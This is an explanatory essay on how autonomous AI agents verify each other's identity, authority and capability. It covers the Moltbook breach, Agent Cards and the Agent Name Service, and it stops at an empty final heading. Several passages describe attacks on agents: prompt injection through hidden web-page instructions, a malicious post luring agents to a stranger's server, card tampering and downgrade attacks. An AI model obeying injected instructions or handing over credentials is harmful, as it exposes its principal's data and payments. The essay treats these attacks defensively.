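# Trust between autonomous AI agents: identity, credentials, capability and standards of behaviour

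## What one agent must learn about another before relying on it

AI agents are AI systems that take actions over several steps with little human direction, such as searching the web, filling in forms, writing and running code, or buying things. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT. As companies and individuals use more of them, an agent often transacts with another that strangers built and control. Trust causes little trouble within a single company, because one administrator sets up every agent and keeps the records, but nobody does this between companies. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey of the field, that agents in an open network may not share an identity provider, audit mechanism or reputation system.

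Suppose Alice asks her travel agent, a piece of software that a travel company runs for her, to book two nights in Lisbon for no more than 300 euros. It finds a hotel that takes bookings through its own agent, which a different company runs. The two agents have never dealt with each other, and no person is watching either of them. Alice is the travel agent's principal, the person it acts for. The hotel's agent is the relying party, which must decide whether to act on the travel agent's claims. If it holds a room because of a message from the travel agent, it cannot sell that room to anyone else. It needs answers to four questions.

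1. Who is this? Which agent sent the message, and which company runs it?
2. On whose authority does it act? Did Alice ask for a room, and does her permission cover this one at this price?
3. Can it do what it claims? Can it pay, get the dates right and make sense of the cancellation terms?
4. Will it behave as agreed, now and after it has the room?

Alice's agent needs to answer the same four questions about the hotel's agent, which might be a fraud or sell rooms the hotel does not have.

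A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The message may really come from the travel company's agent, but Alice may never have asked for a room; she may have typed "look into Lisbon", and the agent may have treated that as an order. Even if she did ask, and can show it, the agent may confuse 4 May with 5 April. An agent that has passed every booking test may still reserve rooms at six hotels and cancel five of them an hour before the deadline. It may also read a web page with hidden instructions for agents, an attack known as prompt injection, and start asking the hotel for other guests' details. A yes to a later question does not imply a yes to an earlier one either, since a very capable agent can work for a thief.

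Zhu and colleagues divide the problem differently, into five kinds of trust. They group identity and capability together, and add the origin of information, the robustness of groups and the settling of accounts afterwards. The additions are real problems. For example, an honest agent can pass on a false description of a room. But identity and capability should be treated separately because they require different evidence. A computer can verify who signed a message in well under a second, but no similarly quick check can show whether the signer understands a cancellation policy.

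### Keys, signatures and certificates

Authentication means checking that a party controls the identity it claims, and it usually relies on key pairs. A key pair is two large numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature is another number, which the owner computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. If someone changes 300 euros to 3,000, the check fails. In practice the signer usually signs a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct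 a different file that gives that hash. The travel company can also publish a hash of its agent's instructions, so that an auditor who later sees the instructions can tell whether anyone has altered them.

To authenticate the travel agent, the hotel's agent sends it a new random number. The travel agent's software signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature, which the hotel's agent checks against the public key. If the hotel's agent reused a number, an eavesdropper who had recorded the earlier signature could present it again.

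Bearer tokens work without any of this. They are secret strings that give access to whoever holds them. The most common example is the API key, which a customer's program sends with each request to an online service. A thief who copies the key gets the same access as the customer.

The signature check does not show that the public key belongs to the travel company, and not to somebody who generated a key pair that morning. The hotel's agent can establish this with a certificate, a statement that ties a public key to a name and is signed by a party the agent already trusts. The signer is the issuer, the travel company's agent that presents the certificate is the holder, and the hotel's agent is the relying party. Browsers use certificates in the same way. Before opening a secure connection, a browser checks a certificate in which an issuer vouches that the key belongs to the web address. The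 issuer vouches for nothing else, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate for its own address. A certificate is one type of credential, the general word for an issuer's signed statement about an agent. Other credentials can contain test results or permissions. With any credential, the relying party relies on the issuer's word instead of a stranger's.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for tying agents to their operators, notes that authentication by key guarantees neither the operator's physical identity nor the integrity of the agent's code. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key made it. That person may have stolen the key, or may hold many keys and use them to secretly control many identities, known as Sybil identities. Key pairs take almost no effort to generate, so a hotelier could give two hundred invented guests a valid key each and have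 them all praise his hotel.

### Why existing logins fit agents badly

An agent has no body and nobody at the screen to type a password or read a code off a phone, so it doesn't fit login systems designed for people. It doesn't fit those designed for software either, because they depend on a program doing tomorrow what it did today.

An AI agent can exist in many copies. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run any number of instances at once, and that only tying an agent to particular hardware could ensure there is just one. If a travel company runs forty copies of its agent under one name and one copy starts spamming hotels, a hotel can only block all forty or none.

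The company can also change the agent behind the name overnight, by switching to a cheaper model or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape how the agent acts), while keeping the same account and key. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish four things that people lump together as an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that a principal has passed to it. The best-developed technology covers the running process. It can prove that the other party is a trusted process, but not what that process will do next.

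Agents can also create other agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who delegates her financial planning to an agent, which creates a second agent for market analysis and brings in a third for tax. Should the market analyst receive all the planner's permissions, or only access to market data? If the tax agent opens client files it had no right to see, who is responsible? OAuth, the standard for letting one application use a person's account at another, handles a single delegation well but a chain of them badly.

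Often no person is there to log in. Huang and colleagues imagine an online shop with thousands of shopping assistants that each exist for a few minutes, and no employee will approve a code for every one. Many companies use shared API keys instead. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents this way, and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. When agents share a key, the logs show them all as a single customer.

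### The first proposals for an agent's ID

Two early papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe what an agent's identity document might contain. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) dates from a time when commercial systems could already search the web and send emails but struggled with complex tasks. It proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning one user's run of it with its own history, roughly a single chat session. The model is an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance record. Each ID would consist of a unique identifier plus attributes, and the paper gives examples of these in four groups.

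| Kind of attribute | Examples | What the hotel's agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Earlier incidents | Whether others have had trouble with this agent |
| Properties | The system card (a published description of the system); evaluation results | What the system does well and where it tends to fail |
| Context | System prompt; external memory | Whether somebody has planted hostile instructions |
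| Relationships | Instances that created this one, or that it created | Whether the agent is one of a crowd under a single user |

For a first trial, Chan and his co-authors suggested that the ID include only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to "ancestor" and "descendant" instances. Online services, the agent's own user and other agents would receive the ID during a transaction, and auditors and regulators might see it later. Not everyone would see all of it, and the user's name might be visible only to the authorities. In one scenario, a user sets an agent to making scam phone calls, and the agent creates helpers at several different AI companies. Each helper's ID links back to the original agent, so investigators can follow the links to the user. Chan and his co-authors conceded that police could probably trace the internet addresses instead, and that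 the IDs might only save time.

They also listed the conditions for trusting an ID. It must arrive unaltered and come from its named author, which encrypted connections and signatures can ensure. It must also belong to the instance that presents it. This is harder to ensure because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to his own agent, so they suggested binding the ID cryptographically to each piece of output. Finally, the relying party must trust the author. They left aside this last condition and the question of whether the ID's attributes are accurate, arguably the two issues that matter most to the hotel. An ID can pass every cryptographic check and still be out of date. Chan and colleagues noted that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

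The other limits the paper acknowledges are mostly practical. It has no worked-out method for people who run a model on their own machines. Owners can lend an ID or use it to buy something for someone else, as adults buy alcohol for minors. Records of where an ID has been used can expose its user. If IDs became common, agents without them might be shut out, which would leave people little choice about adopting them. The paper therefore recommends limited experiments, in which a service might slow down agents that show no ID but should still let them in.

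*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company subject to the law, from certification, which provides assurance about the agent's properties and behaviour. An agent ID would contain both. It would also connect an agent's activity across services, and a sub-agent with its creator. OAuth tokens, which each belong to one service, do neither. A certificate might list the tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, how it handles sensitive information, and how capable it is. Capability matters because stronger agents may be better at hijacking weaker ones with prompt injection, so a user might want her agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

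The second paper raises more concerns about certification than the first, with good reason. Some properties may be impossible to verify, in which case a certificate gives false comfort. The certifier may also fail to do the checks. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out none, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A bad system can also be hard to replace once everyone uses it. The internet's routing protocol lets any network claim a route to any other without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally sent out such a claim and took YouTube down worldwide. The verifiable version of the protocol has still spread only slowly.

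### Whether existing standards are enough

Huang and colleagues took up the idea of agent IDs and argued that adapting existing protocols would not be enough. They proposed a new framework built on decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, which let an agent prove things about itself without an account at a central provider. Their example, in which two agents from "AlphaCorp" and "BetaInc" must authenticate each other without any prior arrangement, poses the same problem as Alice's booking.

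*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that consults a language model in a loop, and the industry already knows how to identify running programs. Each program gets a unique identifier. A provisioning service inspects the program and its surroundings and, if they pass, issues a credential that binds the identifier to a key. The credential expires soon, so a stolen one is of little use, and the program collects a new one automatically. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern". It also forbids giving the language model any access to the credentials, so that an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them.

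Lombardo writes in *Assembly Required*, an essay on how the draft came about, that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." There is evidence for this, since the component standards are in wide use, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs authenticate with short-lived credentials of this kind instead of static keys. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is official work in progress but not yet a standard. Kasselman and colleagues have a stake in the draft, as several of them work for companies that sell identity services. But even Otsuka and colleagues, who think that agents need an identity system designed from first principles, rate this kind of workload identity as production-ready. It is the only one of the ten standards and policy documents in their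 comparison that they rate that way.

The engineers seem to be right about much of this. Automatic, short-lived credentials suit thousands of shopping assistants that each run for three minutes. Otsuka and colleagues are right that proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. But this is a weaker objection to credentials than it looks, because passports are useful even though they don't guarantee their bearers' conduct.

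The draft covers less of the hotel's problem than the slogan suggests. Its identifiers are unique only within a trust domain, a set of systems under one administrator that accept the same issuers. The travel company and the hotel's software company are separate domains, so the hotel's agent still needs a reason to accept the travel company's issuer. Lombardo lists cross-domain use and human approval in the middle of a task as gaps, and newer drafts are addressing both. The draft shows how to carry Alice's permission once somebody has spelled it out, but leaves out of scope how software should turn "two nights in Lisbon, somewhere nice" into permissions. Other methods are needed to check the travel agent's capability, such as whether it can tell May from April.

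## Moltbook: an agent network that could not verify its members

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, laid out like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht, who runs the software company Octane AI, opened it on 28 January 2026. It is mainly for agents built on OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant and can give it access to its owner's files and accounts. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion about lobsters and written manifestos against humanity, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Thousands of agents with different owners were using the site, which had almost no way to tell who or what they were.

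### How an agent joined

An owner gave an agent a sign-up link and the agent registered itself, as TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes. Moltbook's database then held three secret strings for the agent, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz.

The API key was the agent's login, and Moltbook treated anything sent with it as the agent's post or message. The claim token let a person claim ownership of the agent, which involved posting from an account on X. The verification code, a short string such as "claw-8RQT", was used in registration, apparently to match the owner's post to the right agent.

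The claim step partly established who was responsible for an agent, since somebody with a known X account had claimed it. After that, everything depended on the API key, a bearer token. None of the three strings depended on what software, if any, was behind the account.

### The open database

Schlicht said publicly that an AI had written all of the site's code. The site stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. Websites that use Supabase often send a public key for the database to every visitor's browser. This is harmless if the site's owner has set rules about which rows a visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had set none. Wiz's researchers found the public key within minutes and used it to retrieve agents' names and API keys, including those of the most popular agents.

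The researchers could read about 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which had nothing to do with Moltbook. Anyone with an agent's API key could post and send messages as that agent. The researchers could also write to the database directly, which they showed by changing the text of an existing post.

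Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same hole and that the news site 404 Media confirmed it. Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the hole in four steps over about three hours. According to Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*, the site then went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February with every API key reset.

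Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that an "agent" on the site could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, one scripted by a person, or a person. Three separate weaknesses made this possible, and they need different remedies.

### Stolen keys

The first weakness was that a stolen key was enough to impersonate an agent. Authentication with key pairs would have prevented this kind of theft, because Moltbook would have stored only the agents' public keys, which cannot be used to log in. Even with ordinary API keys, the site could have stored only a hash of each one, which is enough to check a key that an agent presents but useless to a thief.

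Neither precaution would have protected the posts. Moltbook's first repair stopped outsiders from reading the agents' keys, but for more than an hour after that, anyone could still rewrite any post without logging in. If each agent had signed its posts, readers could have detected the changes, provided they had the agent's public key from somewhere other than Moltbook's database. An intruder who can write to the database can also replace any public key stored there.

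A limit on registrations would not have stopped account theft, because the thief takes over an existing account. A test for being an AI would not have stopped it either, since thieves can run AI systems too. An agent that falls for a prompt injection will use its own valid key to sign whatever it was tricked into writing.

### One person, half a million agents

Wiz found that about 17,000 human owners were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Reports that give Moltbook 32,000 agents come from its first days, when the count was rising very fast. Within the first week, Schlicht said that more than 37,000 agents had used the site. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian article that relayed his figure from NBC News, added a newer estimate of 150,000.

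The count soon passed 1.4 million, and one man may have been responsible for much of the increase. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single OpenClaw agent, according to a Russian report, Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Nagli told Fortune he could register a million in minutes.

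The average of 88 is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. If Nagli's accounts were among the 1.5 million, he owned a third of Moltbook's agents and had registered them while testing its sign-up form. Most accounts also did nothing visible. Li's data for the first fourteen days contain posts or comments from 55,932 accounts, less than 4% of the number registered.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January. The posts carried the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans", and a single human operator was probably behind them. Resetting the keys did not stop the mass posting. On 5 February, two days after the restart, four accounts flooded the site with comments, which made up about a third of all the comments Li collected for the site's early period. When several of the four commented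 on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Li takes this as evidence of one operator, though the comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, which is some evidence against a single operator.

A limit on how fast an account can post would have stopped Hackerclaw, and a limit on registrations would have slowed Nagli down. A cap on agents per owner is harder to enforce, because it works only if one owner cannot easily pose as several. Moltbook identified owners by their X accounts, and one person can open several. It is harder to get several passports or bank cards, but requiring them would make people give up some anonymity to take part.

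Key pairs would have made no difference, since a program can generate half a million of them. A test for being an AI would not have helped much either, because Nagli used a real agent to register his accounts, and it could presumably have taken the test for each one.

One person running 88 agents is a problem only when others mistake the agents for independent participants, and any system of votes or public ratings makes that mistake easy. Moltbook sensibly displayed owners' X handles on agents' profiles, but this does not expose an owner who uses several handles.

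### Proving that an account is an AI

Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI. A person could write a post, submit it with a one-line command, and have it appear as an AI agent's post.

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles with distorted letters or pictures of traffic lights, to admit people and keep programs out. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why credentials cannot do the reverse and admit AI agents while keeping people out. An operator can give the same login token to a person, a simple script or an AI agent, and checking the token does not reveal which of them is using it. Decentralised identifiers have the same limit.

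Several programmers had already built puzzles that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as computing a hash within a few seconds. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script can solve these without any AI. Their own test requires an applicant to act (here, by sending web requests), reason about a text, and remember information between rounds, all at once. The server generates a scenario from a random seed, and the applicant must work out from it which web addresses to visit and in what order, using what it learned in earlier rounds. A script fails because it cannot understand the scenario. The designers also set a time limit that is far longer than an AI needs but far too short for a person to read the scenario and respond.

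This is a clever design, but the evidence for it is thin. Xu and colleagues ran trials with real agents but only simulated the human applicants, using a model of how fast people read and decide. The more serious problem is that a person can have an agent solve the puzzle and then type the post by hand. Passing the test shows that the applicant had a capable AI available at that moment, but not who wrote the posts that followed.

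In early February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before posting. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the spring this was a timed challenge, and ten failures led to suspension. 10a Labs notes that people can solve the puzzle by hand or with a language model, and then post through a script as before.

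It is unclear what such a test should establish. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Fortune that "there's definitely no definition for an authentic AI". Owners set their agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues put agents on Moltbook that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in this file. The one told to be terse averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one told to explain things averaged 261. If an owner writes "you despise humanity" in the file and the agent then posts a manifesto, the AI wrote it, but it would be odd to call it the AI's idea. Signed evidence of which software is running would not show whose idea a post was, because the owner can still tell the software what to write.

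### How much of it was autonomous

Moltbook could not reliably verify members when they joined, so researchers had to judge from later behaviour whether a person was directing an agent's posts. Li's method relies on OpenClaw agents waking on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to check Moltbook and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which disrupts the regular pattern of posting.

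Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2, while one that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours has a coefficient above 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence.

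Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including the lobster religion, machine consciousness and hostility to humans, to the first account to raise each one. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

These percentages are rough. They are shares of accounts, and the autonomous accounts posted about twice as often as the others, so their share of posts may well be higher. The classification would count a timed script with no AI as autonomous, and might miss an AI agent that posted only when it found something relevant. Li checked the classification against promotional language in the posts and details of the owners' X accounts, and found no association with either.

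That leaves the shutdown as the main evidence that the method works, but Li explains its aftermath in two contradictory ways. In one passage, Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, and explains that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the reset and log them in again. In another, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts over the first few days to agents that needed no such help and resumed before their owners did. The finding about the viral themes is more persuasive, although it too depends partly on the same measure.

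Later studies have mostly left the question open. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check whether the accounts in its data were non-human, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of the content may come from people imitating agents.

Whether a person or a machine wrote a post may not matter much to an agent that reads it. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as outright malicious. One offered free access to a Claude model through a stranger's server, which could have let the stranger read everything an agent sent. 10a Labs argues that such a trap works equally well whether a person or a machine sets it. Similarly, if Alice typed the booking messages herself and pretended to be software, the hotel in Lisbon would lose nothing, as long as the booking was genuine and she paid.

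### Moltbook under Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents at the time. By May, Wilson and colleagues were citing a figure from the site of just over 200,000 "human-verified" agents. The label presumably means that a person has claimed the agent, so it describes the owner rather than the agent.

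Meta did not disclose the price it paid for Moltbook. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". Alice's travel agent could use a directory like that to find the hotel's agent, but it would still need a reason to believe that the entry under the hotel's name belonged to the hotel.

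## Agent Cards and the Agent Name Service: finding an agent and confirming who runs it

Before Alice's travel agent can ask for a room, it needs the address of the hotel's agent and some evidence that the agent at that address belongs to the hotel. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) mainly helps with the address. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, says more than 150 organisations support it. A newer project, the Agent Name Service (ANS), is meant to confirm who runs the agent.

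### What an Agent Card contains

An agent that accepts requests under A2A must publish an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0, lists three ways to find the card. If the travel agent knows the hotel's domain, it can fetch the card from the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on that domain. It can also search a registry, a catalogue of cards, for agents that book rooms in Lisbon, or its developer can enter the address by hand. *Agent Discovery in A2A* notes that A2A has no standard interface for registries, so a travel agent that searches three of them may need separate code for each.

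Here is an invented card for the hotel's agent. A software company built the agent and hosts it under the hotel's own domain.

| Field | Entry on the card | Required? | Only self-declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Hotel Aurora Booking Agent | Yes | Yes |
| Description | Books and cancels rooms at Hotel Aurora, Lisbon | Yes | Yes |
| Provider | Hotel Aurora, with a link to its website | No | Yes |
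| Version | 2.3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Interfaces | `book.hotelaurora.example/a2a`, A2A 1.0 | Yes | No: a certificate can confirm the domain |
| Capabilities | Sends live updates while it works | Yes | Yes, but easy to try out |
| Input and output | Text and structured data | Yes | Yes, but easy to try out |
| Skills | "Book a room": finds a free room and reserves it | Yes | Yes |
| Security schemes | Log in with OAuth | No | Yes, but easy to try out |
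| Signatures | One, made with the key "aurora-2026" | No | No: anyone with the right public key can check it |

The provider field is meant to show who is behind the agent, but it is optional, and a fraudster can enter any company's name. The skills field is compulsory, but the specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and neither requires nor recommends testing them. (A later section covers ways to check an agent's skills.) The domain is better supported because the travel agent can check the server's certificate when it connects. However, the specification only recommends this check, although it requires encrypted connections in production.

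A public card can also reveal too much. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* guide warns that cards may contain internal addresses or descriptions of sensitive skills. An agent can therefore reserve a fuller card for clients that have logged in.

A2A helps the hotel's agent much less than it helps the travel agent. Only an agent that receives requests has to publish a card, so the travel agent may not have one. The hotel's agent must check each request against the login requirements on its own card, but the travel agent has to get the credentials outside A2A. That works between regular business partners, but two agents that have had no earlier dealings may have no way to do it.

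### Signing a card

The card's publisher can sign it so that readers can detect changes. The publisher's software leaves out the signatures field and puts the rest of the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, because otherwise one extra space would make the signature check fail. It then signs the result and adds the signature and the name of the key to the card. The travel agent's software puts the card into the same form, again without the signatures field, and checks the signature with the public key.

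This matters most when a card arrives through a registry or from a saved copy. Someone who altered the address on a card could redirect Alice's booking, and perhaps her payment details, to their own server. According to AG2's *Card signing*, the AG2 toolkit for building agents checks every card it takes in, including those from registries, if the developer turns checking on.

The travel agent still needs the right public key. The specification allows the publisher to include a web address for the key alongside the signature. An attacker who replaces the card can sign the new one with his own key and include that key's address, and the signature will be valid. The travel agent can avoid this by keeping a list of trusted keys, but the list won't include a key for a hotel it has never dealt with. It could instead accept only keys fetched from the hotel's domain. The signature then proves that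 the card came from someone who controls the domain, which is about as much as the connection's certificate proves.

A client may also be unable to check a card's signature because it receives only part of the card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documentation describes a trimmed card with only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills, which are not enough to check a signature that covers the whole card.

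### How an agent registers with ANS

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed a directory for agents modelled on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into the numerical addresses of computers. Two of the people behind it, Ken Huang and Vineeth Sai Narajala, also wrote the zero-trust framework that called for a new identity system built on decentralised identifiers. ANS is more conservative than that framework. "We didn't need to reinvent the wheel," Narajala said in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents*.

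Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out a revised design. The lead author works for GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. In this version, the hotel's agent would have the name `ans://v2.3.0.book.hotelaurora.example`, which consists of a fixed prefix, a version number and a domain. A registration authority checks new agents and records them:

1. The software company sends the authority the domain, the version number, the address where the agent takes requests, and a public key. It keeps the private key.
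2. The authority asks the company to put a particular value in the domain's DNS records or on its website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The authority obtains two certificates. The server certificate is the kind that any secure website has, and covers only the domain. The identity certificate covers the full name, including the version. Industry rules do not let public issuers put names like this in their server certificates, so ANS needs a private issuer, which other agents must choose to trust.
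4. The authority adds the registration to a public transparency log, along with the fingerprints (hashes) of both certificates. The company may also submit a description of the agent based on its Agent Card, and the authority logs a hash of that too.
5. The company adds several DNS records. One of them points to the agent's entry in the log.

The company does not have to prove its legal identity, but it can supply a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for a registered organisation.

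### How the log exposes tampering

A transparency log is a public list that its operator should only add to. Hashes make it possible to detect whether the operator has changed an old entry.

Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, and C is the hotel agent's registration. The log's software hashes each entry. It hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results into a single value called the root. Changing one character in any entry changes the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

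To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The travel agent hashes C itself, combines it with these two values in the right order, and checks that the result matches the signed root. The proof stays small as the log grows. For a billion entries, it takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

When four more entries arrive, the new root is the hash of the old root and the joint hash of the new entries. An auditor who saved the old root can ask the operator for that joint hash and check that the two produce the new root. If the operator has rewritten C in the meantime, the check fails, because the new root is no longer computed from the root the auditor saved.

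A receipt is a signed proof that an entry is in the log. The hotel's agent can attach it to an extended version of its card, and the travel agent can then check the receipt without contacting the log.

The auditor can catch a dishonest operator only by comparing roots. Such an operator could keep two logs, showing one to the travel agent and the other to auditors. To prevent this, Courtney and colleagues propose copying each root to a public ledger that neither the authority nor the operator controls. They concede that their other safeguards fail if the two collude. The log does not prevent a false registration, but it keeps a lasting record that others can find.

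### One connection, step by step

Suppose the travel company has registered its own agent with ANS as version 1.4.2. If the two agents make all the checks, the connection goes as follows:

1. The travel agent looks up `book.hotelaurora.example` in DNS and opens a connection.
2. The hotel's server presents its server certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The travel agent checks the certificate as a browser would.
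3. The hotel's server asks for a certificate in return. The travel agent presents its identity certificate and proves that it holds that key. The server checks that the private ANS issuer signed the certificate.
4. The two sides now have an encrypted connection. The travel agent follows the hotel's DNS record to the log, fetches the entry and its receipt, and checks the receipt.
5. It checks that the entry is for this domain and contains the fingerprint of the certificate that the server presented.
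6. It checks that the registration is still active. The receipt cannot show this, because the original entry stays in the log after a revocation. *ans-verify*, a software library for these checks, can use a separate signed statement of the agent's status that expires.
7. The hotel's agent looks up the travel agent's entry for version 1.4.2 and compares the name and the identity certificate's fingerprint.

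If every check passes, the travel agent sends its request for a room.

Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking, so a client can also do less. Bronze covers only the ordinary certificate check, Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records, and Gold also checks the log. The levels describe what the client checked, so the hotel cannot truthfully advertise its agent as Gold. If the log is unreachable, the client may continue at a lower level under the draft and record that it did so. This keeps bookings going during an outage, but an attacker who can block access to the log may be able to force the weaker check.

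The library is stricter by default and rejects the connection after any error. But by default it also accepts a log at whatever address the DNS records contain, so an attacker who has taken over those records could point the library to their own log. Developers can prevent this by listing the logs they trust.

### What a successful check proves

The travel agent has now verified that the server holds the private key registered for `book.hotelaurora.example`, that whoever registered the hotel's agent controlled the domain at the time, and that the registration is current. The hotel's agent has verified the same things about the travel agent.

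Neither agent has learned whether the other is competent or honest. ANS also doesn't establish whether Alice asked for the booking, so her permission has to arrive separately, as a delegation token. The Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes this limit accurately: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

A successful check also doesn't show that the agent is unchanged. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Their rules require a new registration whenever the software changes, but the authority has to rely on the operator's account of what the software is. If the software company switches the hotel's agent to a cheaper model tonight without registering the change, all seven steps will still succeed tomorrow. The draft's monitor compares an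 agent's DNS records and published card with the log, so it would detect a new card but not a new model. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what software is running to future work.

Two claims in the publicity for ANS go beyond what the design in the draft can do. Biometric Update reported that the system detects whether an agent's code has changed. *Discover Verified AI Agents*, GoDaddy's page for its own registry, promises "no more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does".

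### Look-alike names and stolen domains

Courtney and colleagues also describe a payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. The payment agent cannot tell that the domain does not belong to the supplier.

ANS does not solve this problem by itself. The owner of `hotel-aurora.example` can pass the domain test, register an agent and satisfy even a Gold check, because he does control that domain. A Legal Entity Identifier would help if the authority confirmed that the applicant was entitled to use it, but the identifier is optional. Getting the right domain from another source, such as Alice's last booking confirmation or an official list of hotels, is a more dependable defence. Searching the log for names that resemble its own might also help the hotel.

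Small businesses have a related problem, because they often use someone else's domain. If the software company had put the agent at `aurora.staysoft.example`, a successful check would show only that the software company runs it. The hotel could sign a statement authorising the company to act for it, and the agent could include that statement in its card. Such a statement is a verifiable credential, the subject of the next section.

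A thief who takes over the hotel's real domain is harder to detect. He can pass the authority's test of domain control, get new certificates, and change the fingerprint in the DNS records to match. The authority repeats the test at each renewal and new version, but he can pass it then too. The draft also requires the authority to revoke an active registration if a different operator registers an agent on the same domain. This rule is sensible when the hotel has sold its domain, but it also lets a thief replace the hotel's registration with his own. The log records the change of operator, so a travel agent that has booked there before could notice it and ask Alice before paying.

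If the thief copies the server's private key instead, he does not need to register anything. The checks succeed until somebody notices the theft and revokes the certificate. The draft sets a target of under five minutes for a revocation to show up, but only for identity certificates. The public issuer of a server certificate revokes it through a separate system, and noticing the theft may take weeks.

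### Version changes

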